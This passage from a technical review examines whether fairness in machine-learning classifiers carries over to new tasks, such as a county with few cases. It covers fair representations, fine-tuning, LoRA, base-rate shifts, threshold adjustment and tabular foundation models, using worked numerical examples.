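LAFTR was the fairest method on seven of the ten conditions, and it was only slightly less accurate than the others. Madras and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20% over the new network, but their figures for the individual conditions average about 40%. LAFTR's representation still contained some information about age group, since a separate network could predict the group from it 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

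The penalty on predictions made the original predictions fairer, but a new head trained on the same network's representation was almost as unfair as one trained on an ordinary network's. Few-shot methods such as Fair-MAML also penalise only predictions, so if a county replaces the output layer of such a model, the training method gives it no reason to expect the new layer to be fair.

### Limits on what a representation can guarantee

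Fair representations were meant to let one organisation clean the data once so that everyone else could train fair classifiers on the result. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this can't work in general. Their first result concerns demographic parity in an unknown population. For any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer, there is a population made up of the people it accepts from one group and the people it rejects from the other. In that population, the classifier accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A representation that permits even one useful classifier therefore can't guarantee demographic parity for every population. LAFTR's bound doesn't contradict this because it applies only to a known distribution.

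The main result concerns equalized odds and holds even if the population stays the same. If two tasks have different labels and at least one has unequal base rates, no representation can both allow perfect predictions on the two tasks and guarantee that every head satisfies equalized odds on both.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants. In group 1, 60 people will not reoffend, and in group 0, 40 will not. In each group, 50 people will appear in court when summoned. If the representation allows perfect predictions of reoffending, one possible head accepts exactly the people who will not reoffend, so it accepts 60 from group 1 and 40 from group 0. As a predictor of court appearance, this head violates equalized odds. With equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, it would accept the same number of people from each group, because the base rates for appearance are equal.

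The theorem's statement omits a necessary exception. If the second label is the exact opposite of the first, as with "reoffends" and "does not reoffend", a representation that contains only this label meets all the conditions.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible head, including one chosen by somebody who wants to discriminate. A representation can still work well in practice on many tasks. A county that trains for accuracy would not use a predictor of reoffending to predict court appearance, and a perfectly accurate head always satisfies equalized odds.

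Positive results exist under narrower conditions. *Fair Representation* (2021) proposes a representation that guarantees exact fairness on unknown tasks under seven group-fairness measures when those measures don't conflict, and approximate fairness when they do. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) is closer to meta-learning because it learns one shared representation from several tasks under a fairness constraint. Both accuracy and fairness carried over well to unseen tasks, but the method is linear, and the paper leaves the extension to neural networks for later work.

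### Two experiments on retraining the output layer

In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) replace LAFTR's adversary with a penalty on *distance covariance*. This statistic measures whether people with similar representations also tend to have similar sensitive attributes, and it is zero only if the two are independent. In their main experiments, they apply the penalty separately within each outcome class, which suits equalized odds.

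After training, they froze the encoder, discarded the head and trained a new one for accuracy alone. The table shows the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, combined over all outcome classes and averaged over 20 runs:

| Dataset (prediction, sensitive attribute) | Ordinary training | Original fair head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, sex) | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Bank Marketing (deposit, age) | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.73 |
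| BIOS (occupation, sex) | 15.59 | 9.01 | 9.52 |
| MOJI (sentiment, dialect) | 38.95 | 10.47 | 10.93 |
| CelebA (wavy hair, sex) | 29.14 | 3.49 | 5.49 |

Where the fair encoder had reduced the gap a lot, over 90% of the reduction remained after retraining. Where the reduction was tiny, retraining could reverse it, and on Bank Marketing the model with the new head was slightly less fair than an ordinarily trained one. Accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points. This is good evidence that fairness can persist, but the setting was favourable because each new head predicted the same label as the old one, for the same kind of people, with plenty of data.

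Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *AI Supply Chains*, a study of how one organisation's choices affect others that build on its model. They trained over 10,000 models on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The models predicted the type of bird, and the study treated the background as the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained base models with fairness penalties of different strengths, then retrained only the final layer on a separate fifth of the images, again with a range of penalties.

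The base model's fairness did not carry over directly to the fine-tuned models. Stronger fairness penalties in the base model also worsened the trade-off available to the final layer, so accuracy was lower at the same fairness gap. The base model's penalty affected this trade-off more than the fine-tuning penalty did. A county that fine-tunes a heavily penalised model could therefore lose accuracy without getting a fairer model.

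Part of this trade-off comes from the data. Two-thirds of the birds on water backgrounds are water birds, compared with half of those on land, so a perfect predictor has a demographic-parity gap of 17 points. Base training that removes this gap probably also discards information about the birds, which a new final layer can't recover. A perfect predictor does have equal false positive rates, and Hopkins and colleagues found a milder trade-off for this criterion.

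#### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the penalties act on different parts of the model. Shi and colleagues penalise the representation, whereas Hopkins and colleagues penalise the base model's predictions. The network whose fairness didn't carry over in the medical experiment also had a penalty on its predictions. With this kind of penalty, fine-tuning can make the final layer combine the same features differently.

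The size of the new head's weights also matters. Suppose a feature reveals the group, and base training shrinks it to a tenth of its original size. With a weight of 1 in the old head, the feature hardly affects the predictions, but a new head with a weight of 10 restores its full effect. In Hopkins and colleagues' theoretical analysis, undoing a stricter constraint likewise requires larger weights in the final layer.

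Shi and colleagues' guarantee depends on this too. For heads in a certain class of smooth functions, they prove that

$$\text{gap in average score} \;\le\; \frac{M}{2p(1-p)}\,\text{dCov}$$

where p is one group's share of the population, dCov is the square root of their distance covariance between the group and the representation, and M limits how sharply the head can respond to small differences. If M is ten times larger, the permitted gap is too. The bound is also 2.8 times weaker when one group makes up 10% of the population than when the groups are equal in size. Yes-or-no decisions add a further error term, because a sharp threshold doesn't belong to this class of functions. The experiments don't check the bound numerically.

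### Keeping a fairness term during fine-tuning

Large pretrained models have too many weights for most users to retrain. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Because the correction changes the representation, LoRA doesn't preserve fairness the way a frozen encoder can, even though the original weights stay fixed.

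Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with and without fairness terms in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. They started from an ordinary image model with 86.6 million weights, so their experiment shows whether fine-tuning can add fairness, not whether existing fairness survives. In their setup, one organisation has the task labels, another has the sensitive attributes, and they exchange only LoRA corrections. For a county that doesn't record race, a state agency could hold the sensitive attributes.

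In their most successful method, the second organisation trains a correction that predicts sex. The first then trains its own correction with a term meant to keep the two from overlapping. The published formula for this term is lowest when the product of the two corrections' matrices is the identity matrix, whereas non-overlapping corrections would give zero, so it may contain a misprint. They also tested adversarial training, which penalises representations that reveal sex. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between men and women in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

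| Prediction | No fairness term | Non-overlap term | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 40 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Bald | 43.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Smiling | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The large improvement for baldness probably depends on very few people. The model labelled fewer than one woman in a thousand as bald, and the averages are consistent with it recognising about half of the bald women in the test set without the fairness term and all of them with it. If the test set included only a handful of bald women, two or three more correct predictions could account for the difference.

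The non-overlap term changed demographic-parity gaps by at most 0.3 points on any task. Adversarial training reduced the gaps for age and smiling but increased the baldness gap from 8.6 to 12.8 points, and it lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Kamalaruban and colleagues also tried subtracting the correction that predicts sex before fine-tuning, but saw no clear benefit.

### Changing the data instead of the model

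Another approach changes the data that users receive and keeps the training procedure the same. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests this on language models fine-tuned to make predictions from tables. Applying existing bias-reduction methods to the data before fine-tuning cut three fairness gaps by 39% to 45% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning, for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models were fine-tuned on the full datasets.

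Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) ask when such a benefit carries over to models that the data provider hasn't seen. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, the provider trains a transformation of the features, and optionally the labels, so that its own model is accurate and fair on the transformed data. Users then train whatever models they like on that data. In a toy regression problem, three kinds of user model balanced accuracy and fairness better with this transformation than with two older methods that make the groups' features as similar as possible.

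The theory measures unfairness by ρ, a correlation between predictions and group that also captures nonlinear relationships and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the provider's transformation lowers ρ for its own model by 0.2. The guaranteed improvement for a user's model is 0.2 minus several terms, one of which is

$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2\rho'}$$

where ρ′ is the same kind of correlation between the two models' predictions on the transformed data. If ρ′ is 0.95, d is 0.32, so the theorem guarantees no improvement at all. Even with the other terms at zero, ρ′ would have to exceed 0.98. The user's model must also belong to the class of models that the provider searched, and its predictions must not change too abruptly with the features.

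The transformation also poses a practical obstacle because users need each new person's sensitive attribute to apply it. A county would need to know each new defendant's group before making a prediction.

### From thousands of examples to ten

None of these fine-tuning experiments used a small target dataset. Madras and colleagues trained and tested their new heads on about 20,000 patients, Shi and colleagues used full benchmark datasets, and Kamalaruban and colleagues fine-tuned on 70% of each of two photograph collections, one with 20,000 images and the other with 202,599. Waterbirds is smaller, but a fifth of its images is still far more than a ten-person support set.

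With ten examples, fine-tuning for accuracy can make a model unfair even if group and outcome are unrelated in the population. Suppose half of the population is in each group and the county draws ten people at random. In about 11% of such samples, group alone is enough to guess the outcome correctly for at least eight of the ten people. If the representation encodes group, a new head may use group to fit the sample and then treat the two groups very differently.

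Freezing a representation that contains no group information would prevent this. LAFTR's bound covers even a head fitted badly to ten people, provided the county's population matches the one used to calculate the bound. However, the head still has to learn the task from those ten examples, and LAFTR needed 30 for reasonable results in Slack and colleagues' experiment on US communities.

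## When does fairness carry over to a task with different base rates or group sizes?

Fine-tuning can make a fair model unfair in a new county. The model can also become unfair without any change to its weights if the county's people differ from those in the training data.

### Four kinds of difference between counties

Three things together describe the data from a county: the sizes of the groups, the base rate within each group, and the features X of people with a given group and label. As a formula,

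$$P(X, Y, A) = P(A)\;P(Y \mid A)\;P(X \mid Y, A)$$

Counties can also differ in how features relate to outcomes, P(Y | X, A). For example, a defendant with two earlier convictions may be more likely to reoffend in one county than in another. This fourth kind of difference overlaps with the others. If base rates change but P(X | Y, A) doesn't, Bayes' rule implies that P(Y | X, A) changes too.

The table shows what each difference does to a *fixed classifier*, one that nobody retrains or fine-tunes:

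| What differs | What stays the same | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Everything within each group | Same | Same |
| Base rates within groups | Features of people with the same group and label | Can change | Same |
| How features relate to outcomes | Features within each group | Same | Can change |
| Features within groups | How features relate to outcomes | Can change | Can change |

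A classifier's predictions depend only on a person's features and perhaps their group, so its acceptance rate in a group stays the same if the distribution of features in that group does. Its true and false positive rates in the group stay the same if the distribution of features among people with each label does. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists both conditions.

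Researchers use conflicting names for these differences. In *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), "covariate shift" means any change in the overall distribution of features. Schrouff and colleagues use it to mean a change that remains after accounting for whatever causes the features.

### What a change in base rates does

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses the case in the second row of the table. It assumes that P(X | Y, A) is the same in the training data (the source) and the new data (the target), while each group's base rate may change by a different amount. This is plausible if, say, a disease becomes more common in one group but its symptoms stay the same.

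Take a classifier that accepts a person with features x from group a if the score f(x, a) reaches a threshold τₐ. Its acceptance rate among people with label y is

$$P_{\text{target}}(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x,a) \ge \tau_a]\; dP_{\text{target}}(x \mid y, a)$$

By assumption, P_target(x | y, a) equals P_source(x | y, a), so the integral, which is the true positive rate for y = 1 and the false positive rate for y = 0, has the same value in the source and target. Any equalized odds gaps between groups therefore stay the same, and a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in the source also satisfies it in the target.

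The overall acceptance rate can still change because, as the first section showed, it equals p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is the group's base rate. Here is what happens if both groups start with a base rate of 0.5 and group 0's then falls to 0.3:

| | Group 1 (base rate 0.5) | Group 0 before (0.5) | Group 0 after (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
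| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The parity gap rises from 0 to 12 points. Precision (the positive predictive value) also diverges between the groups. Now 37% of the group 0 defendants whom the model classifies as low risk reoffend, compared with 20% in group 1.

The acceptance rate moves by the change in base rate times TPR − FPR, so better classifiers drift further.

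Parity can also break when two groups' base rates become more alike. The classifier in the first section reached parity at base rates of 40% and 60%, with false positive rates of 40% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. In a county where both base rates are 50%, it would accept 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1.

#### When parity survives

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a fixed classifier can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates only in special cases. Write Δ for TPR − FPR in each group, and p′ for the new base rates. Parity before and after the change requires

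$$\text{FPR}_0 + p_0\Delta_0 = \text{FPR}_1 + p_1\Delta_1, \qquad \text{FPR}_0 + p_0'\Delta_0 = \text{FPR}_1 + p_1'\Delta_1$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the exact exception:

$$(p_0' - p_0)\,\Delta_0 = (p_1' - p_1)\,\Delta_1$$

In other words, both groups' acceptance rates must change by the same amount. In the worked example, the left side is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12 and the right side is zero, so parity fails. Parity would have held if group 1's base rate had also fallen to 0.3. If Δ were only 0.3 in group 1, that group's base rate would have to fall by 40 percentage points for parity to hold.

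The theorem lists two exceptions: a classifier with Δ = 0 in both groups, and a version of this equation written as a ratio. The ratio is undefined if group 1's base rate doesn't change. In that case, parity still holds only if the classifier is useless for group 0, no matter how well it works for group 1.

Parity does not generally survive when both base rates change by the same factor, although Asiaee and Aryan remark that it does. Suppose a classifier has true and false positive rates of 92% and 32% in group 0, and 80% and 20% in group 1. If the base rates are 20% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, it accepts 44% of each group. If both base rates double, it accepts 56% of group 0 and 68% of group 1.

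Equal precision is also easily lost, because by Chouldechova's formula it carries over only if the odds p/(1 − p) change by the same factor in both groups.

#### Why the base rate changed

Base rates can also fall because the labels change, and then the conclusions reverse. Take 100 people in group 0, half of them low risk, with the same error rates as before. The model accepts 40 of the 50 low-risk people and 10 of the others. Now suppose heavier policing leads to the arrest of 10 of those 40 people, which changes their labels to high risk. The base rate falls from 50% to 40%, but the model still accepts 50 people, so demographic parity is unaffected. The true positive rate falls from 80% to 30/40, or 75%, and the false positive rate rises from 20% to 20/60, or 33%.

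A county therefore needs to know why its base rates are unusual before it can tell which fairness measure will carry over. When the difference is uncertain but limited in size, bounds may help. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) bound how large violations of demographic parity and equalized odds can become under changes in features or in base rates.

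### Fine-tuning changes the classifier

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem covers a fixed classifier, but few-shot methods adapt the model to every new task. Adaptation can destroy the equalized odds that, by the theorem, the unadapted model would have kept.

Suppose the model uses a single score that follows a bell curve for each label, with the same curves in both groups. At a base rate of 50%, the most accurate cut-off gives the familiar rates of 80% and 20%. Group 0's base rate then falls to 30%, and the county fine-tunes for accuracy with plenty of data. If the model can tell the groups apart, it learns a stricter cut-off for group 0:

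| Group 0 at a base rate of 30% | Fixed classifier | Fine-tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 9% |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% |

Group 1 keeps its old rates. Fine-tuning has created a 17-point gap in true positive rates, and the parity gap is now 25 points instead of 12. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it has to use one cut-off for everyone, and equalized odds still holds in this example. A single small step, as in Fair-MAML, would move the cut-off only part of the way, and a fairness penalty would limit the move as far as the local data allow.

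The theorem can still help once fine-tuning ends, because the adapted model is then a fixed classifier. If P(X | Y, A) is the same everywhere, the model has the same error rates in the new county as in the others. A county with ten cases could therefore check equalized odds on thousands of labelled cases from elsewhere. But ten local cases are too few to confirm the assumption, so the county would need some other reason to believe it.

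#### Balanced support sets change the base rate

Drawing K examples of each class, as Zhao and colleagues do in their image study, itself shifts the base rate. With two classes, half of the examples are positive, whatever the share of positives in the county.

Suppose 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 are positive, and the groups are equally large, so 20% of the county is positive. Drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives multiplies the ratio of positives to negatives in each group by four. In a large sample, this raises the base rates to 63% and 31%. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups has a parity gap of 12 points in the county but 19 points in the sample.

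A demographic parity penalty would therefore target the wrong gap even without sampling noise. Equalized odds avoids this problem because it compares people with the same label. Weighting each class by its share of the population would correct the parity gap, but the county would have to know that share.

### Group sizes

All the fairness gaps in this report compare rates calculated within each group, so they don't depend on group sizes. If a fixed classifier accepts 50% of one group and 38% of the other, the gap is 12 points whether the second group makes up half of the county or a tenth of it. Overall accuracy can change with group sizes, though. If accuracy is 90% in the first group and 70% in the second, overall accuracy is 80% when the groups are equally large and 88% when the second group makes up a tenth of the county.

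This holds only if each group stays the same internally. A category such as "non-white" combines several populations. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 90% for one of them and 60% for another. Their combined rate is 75% if the two have equally many positive members, but 66% if the second has four times as many. In that case, the county differs in the distribution of features within the group as well as in the group's size.

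Group sizes matter much more once training starts. Suppose a model has one weight θ, group A's loss is ½θ² and group B's is ½(θ − 10)². If the groups are equally large, minimising the average loss gives θ = 5 and a loss of 12.5 for each group. If only the group sizes change, so that B makes up 10% of the data, the result is θ = 1, with a loss of 0.5 for A and 40.5 for B. The same happens in the outer loop. Shelke and colleagues point out that the gradients from an unbalanced query set mainly reflect the larger group. A small group also makes the measured gap noisier.

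Some fairness penalties also depend on group sizes. PDFM limits the decision boundary covariance, which contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is one group's share. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows the two groups' average distances from the decision boundary to differ by 0.20 if the groups are equally large, but by 0.56 if one group makes up 10%. This makes the same limit looser for counties with small minorities.

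### Restoring parity without new labels

A county may be legally required to satisfy demographic parity. For this case, Asiaee and Aryan propose TAP-GPPS, which adjusts a trained model to new base rates. It needs labelled data from the source but only unlabelled data from the target, such as records of current defendants whose outcomes are still unknown. It also needs each person's group.

The first step is to estimate each group's new base rate. One way is to solve the acceptance-rate formula for p:

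$$p = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the model accepts 38% of group 0 in the new task, and its true and false positive rates on source data are 80% and 20%, the group's new base rate is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 30%. Alternatively, an algorithm can estimate the base rate by repeatedly correcting the predicted probabilities for a guessed base rate, then replacing the guess with the average of the corrected probabilities.

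The second step corrects the predicted probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by the same factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

If a group's base rate falls from 50% to 30%, a prediction of 50% becomes 30%, and a prediction of 80% becomes 63%.

The third step chooses a threshold for each group so that both have the same acceptance rate. The method tries several rates and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error, calculated from the source error rates and the estimated base rates.

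The correction in the second step doesn't change anyone's rank within their group, so for any given acceptance rate, the method accepts the same people with or without it. The correction can only affect which acceptance rate the method chooses.

#### Results

In the main test, Asiaee and Aryan generated artificial data with base rates of 30% and 50% in the source and swapped the two rates in the target. The table gives averages over ten runs. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates.

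| | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| Equal acceptance rates, no correction | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| TAP-GPPS | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Thresholds tuned on labelled target data | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |

The new thresholds removed most of the parity gap. The correction added an advantage of only 0.003, far smaller than the variation between runs. Enforcing parity also made the equalized-odds gap about five times as large, although equalized odds would have carried over without any adjustment.

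On the Adult dataset, Asiaee and Aryan resampled men and women with each label to produce three sets of base rates:

| Base rates of the two sexes | Parity gap, original classifier | Parity gap, TAP-GPPS | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.0% |
| 15% and 40% | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 82.1% |
| 8% and 45% | 21.6 points | 0.6 points | 80.6% |

Accuracy fell by half a point in the first case and by 2.5 points in the second. In the first row, base rates explain only part of the original gap, because base rates 5 points apart could have produced a gap of at most 5 points if the classifier's error rates had been equal for both sexes.

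Resampling within each combination of group and label keeps P(X | Y, A) the same by construction, so these experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real populations meet the assumption. Asiaee and Aryan name two other datasets, COMPAS and a medical survey, but give no results for them.

The method also needs quite a lot of data. On the artificial data, the parity gap fell below 5 points with roughly 500 unlabelled people per group. With ten people, the estimated base rate in the worked example would have a standard deviation of about 26 points.

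### Fairness Warnings

A model can also become unfair because features change, which Slack and colleagues study with Fairness Warnings. The method makes many copies of a test dataset and shifts the average of each feature by a random amount. It then checks whether the model is still fair on each copy, and trains a simple scoring rule to predict this from the shifts.

The first test used an ordinary neural network trained on COMPAS with a demographic-parity penalty. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates was 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8. The model became unfair on 800 of 2,000 shifted datasets. The resulting rule uses only two features. It adds 20 points for each extra prior offence in the average, subtracts 2 for each extra year of average age, and predicts unfairness if the total is below −1. If average prior offences stay the same, a one-year increase in average age is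 therefore enough to predict unfairness. The rule was right for 88% of the held-out shifted datasets.

Slack and colleagues then applied the method to the two fine-tuned Fair-MAML models described earlier, each tested on one US state:

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio between groups before any shift | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Ratio required | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shifted datasets (of 2,000) on which the model was unfair | 966 | 752 |
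| Accuracy of the scoring rule | 71% | 68% |
| Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | 52% | 62% |

About half of the shifts broke parity for a model that fair meta-learning had adapted to the state. The parity rule includes the number of police officers as a feature. If the other features stay the same, an average increase of 29 officers per community, from an original average of 77, triggers the warning.

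These results don't show that parity fails in half of all new states, because both models started close to the limit and moderate changes could push them over it. The shifts were also large, since each numerical feature's average typically moved by about as much as individual communities differ from one another. The method shifts each feature separately, although in reality poverty, population and police numbers tend to rise together.

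The labels and groups don't change, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of different base rates or group sizes. Slack and colleagues also caution that the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee fairness. For equal opportunity, the scoring rule was only 6 points better than always answering "fair".

### Transfers between real populations

#### US states

If US states differed only in base rates and group sizes, a fixed classifier's equal-opportunity gap would be the same everywhere. Ding and colleagues tested this in a second version of their census experiment. They adjusted income predictors to give Black and white residents of one state equal true positive rates, then applied them to the other 49. The gap changed unpredictably between states, as the demographic-parity gap had. Some of this variation is noise, because the survey includes few Black residents from certain states. But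 the result suggests that the features of people with the same race and income label also differ between states.

Moving a model to a later year affected fairness much less than moving it to another state. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gaps in acceptance rates and true positive rates hardly changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. A county might therefore do better with its own data from a few years ago than with another state's current data, although Ding and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

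#### Hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models that became less fair in a new setting. The first identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points.

To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues tested which parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. The prevalence of three conditions differed between the datasets even among patients of the same age and sex, and so did the images of patients with the same condition, age and sex. Group sizes, base rates and features had thus all changed, which they call a *compound shift*, and none of the conditions for fairness to carry over held.

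The second model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients from the general units of one hospital system and tested it on patients from the cardiac units. They adjusted its predictions to equalise either acceptance rates or error rates between age groups. Both adjustments reduced the gap to almost zero on the general units, but on the cardiac units the demographic-parity gap rose slightly, to 0.078, and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

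The adjustment for equalized odds therefore made the model less fair in the new setting. One likely reason is that different patients were at a disadvantage in the two settings. The model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units but better for them in the cardiac units, so a correction that helped them in the general units could widen the gap in the cardiac units.

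Schrouff and colleagues discuss Fair-MAML as a possible remedy but didn't test it, and they note that it comes with no guarantees.

#### Photographs and drawings

Lin and colleagues collected 100,000 face images in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). They tested six methods designed to stay fair on unseen kinds of data, each time leaving one style out of training. When the models predicted whether a person was elderly, the average parity gap between men and women on the missing style was 13 to 15 points. Five other methods, trained on all four styles, had gaps of 7 to 9 points. Because the methods also differed, the new style may not explain all of the increase. The relationship between sex and age label also varies between styles, so leaving one out creates another compound shift.

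### What meta-learning experiments have varied

No published experiment in fair meta-learning appears to change only base rates or group sizes. The closest is Slack and colleagues' 2019 experiment on artificial points. They used four settings for the correlation between group and label across the training tasks, but didn't report results for each setting. All their test tasks used the same setting.

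The standard benchmarks make such a test difficult. In Communities and Crime, the overall base rate is about 50% in every task, and using K examples per class also fixes the base rate in each support set. In Zhao and colleagues' online experiments, the tasks moved from one New York borough to another, which could change base rates, group sizes and features at the same time.

Outside meta-learning, Ding and colleagues changed base rates by moving the income threshold in a reconstruction of the Adult dataset from $6,000 to about $70,000. At the usual $50,000 threshold, the base rate is 24% overall but only about 12% among Black people and 11% among women. The fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by closing them changed substantially with the threshold. Reaching parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. However, they trained new models for each threshold, so this experiment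 doesn't show whether fairness carries over from one base rate to another.

Asiaee and Aryan's resampling would be easy to add to a meta-learning benchmark. Researchers could hold out tasks whose base rates lie outside the training range and measure both fairness gaps before and after adaptation. If equalized odds held before adaptation but not afterwards, fine-tuning would have to be the cause, because resampling leaves P(X | Y, A) unchanged.

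## Can a pretrained model be fair on a new task without fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on ten cases can fit the model to noise and undo any fairness it started with. A *tabular foundation model* avoids fine-tuning by taking a new task's labelled rows as input and making predictions without changing its weights. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, TabPFN, as a learning algorithm that is itself learned.

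### Reading the support set instead of training on it

Hollmann and colleagues pretrained TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make a table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and picks some points in the network as features and one as the label. It then hides the labels of some rows, and TabPFN learns to predict them from everything else in the table. Each table is therefore a task, with the labelled rows as its support set S and the others as its query set. Training looks for the weights φ that minimise

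$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tables}}\big[-\log q_\phi(y \mid x, S)\big]$$

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true label y of a query row x.

MAML's outer loop has the same form, but its inner loop takes gradient steps on S, so each task gets its own weights. TabPFN uses the same weights φ for every task and takes S as input, an approach called *in-context learning*. Pretraining therefore doesn't require differentiating through gradient steps, and adapting to a new county doesn't require choosing a step size.

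TabPFN is a *transformer*, a network whose parts exchange information through weighted averages. Each cell draws on the other cells in its row, then on those in its column. In the newest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the final step of classification is a weighted vote among the labelled rows. If four past defendants get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a new defendant, and only the first two are labelled low risk, the predicted probability of "low risk" is 0.7. Pretraining determines how the network sets these weights, but the votes come from the county's own labels, including any bias in them.

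The synthetic tables contain nothing about crime, counties or race, so TabPFN has learned only what relationships in tables tend to look like. Fair-MAML's starting weights, by contrast, were learned from other US states' data. A county using TabPFN would have to add other counties' rows to the input to benefit from their data.

A county also has no local training loss to which it could add a fairness penalty. It can instead change the rows it gives the model, adjust the predictions afterwards, or use a model whose pretraining already included fairness.

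### How fair is TabPFN without any changes?

*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested whether pretraining on causal networks alone makes TabPFN fairer. The study gave TabPFN up to 5,000 labelled rows and used four datasets: Heart (303 patients), Bank (5,000 clients), Law (about 21,000 students) and Adult.

In one experiment, they added an artificial feature that was misleading on the test data. In the training data, it averaged 1 for people with a positive label and 0 for everyone else. In the test data, it averaged −1 for positives and still 0 for everyone else. The table shows how many predictions stayed the same after this reversal, and TabPFN's accuracy afterwards:

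| Dataset | TabPFN: unchanged | Random forest: unchanged | Logistic regression: unchanged | TabPFN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 87% | 70% | 51% | 87% |
| Bank | 97% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Law | 27% | 62% | 25% | 21% |
| Adult | 82% | 85% | 82% | 75% |

Only the Heart results strongly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that TabPFN is robust to such misleading correlations. The reversal changes the feature only for people with a positive label. About three-quarters of the people in Adult have a negative label, so a model that predicted a negative label for everyone would be about as accurate as TabPFN was. On Law, TabPFN misclassified almost four in five people.

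Resisting the misleading feature didn't make TabPFN fair either. On Heart, its demographic-parity gap after the reversal was 25 points, compared with 7 for logistic regression, although logistic regression was right only half the time.

In a second experiment, the labelled rows were a biased sample. The researchers removed 70% of a particular subgroup, such as women with long working hours in Adult or minority students with high admission-test scores in Law. Each sample had 500 rows. The table gives the equalized-odds gap in percentage points, averaged over two sensitive attributes, for an unbiased sample of the same size and then for the biased one:

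| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4 → 8 | 7 → 12 | 18 → 13 |
| Bank | 49 → 18 | 50 → 39 | 43 → 33 |
| Law | 49 → 33 | 33 → 23 | 41 → 27 |
| Adult | 29 → 34 | 29 → 33 | 25 → 37 |

TabPFN was at least as accurate as both other methods on the biased samples, but its fairness followed no clear pattern. It had the smallest gap on Heart and Bank and the largest on Law, although Liu and colleagues write that its gap on Law was the smallest. On Bank and Law, the biased sample produced smaller gaps than the unbiased one. The Heart figures are doubtful because a 500-row sample from 303 patients must repeat some of them, and the outcome of a repeated patient in the test data would be easy to predict. A version of TabPFN that the researchers had fine-tuned for accuracy gave the same figures on Law and Adult.

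### Choosing or changing the labelled rows

Because the predictions depend on the labelled rows, a county might get fairer results by changing the model's input. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) compared three ways to do this on eight datasets, five of them from US census surveys.

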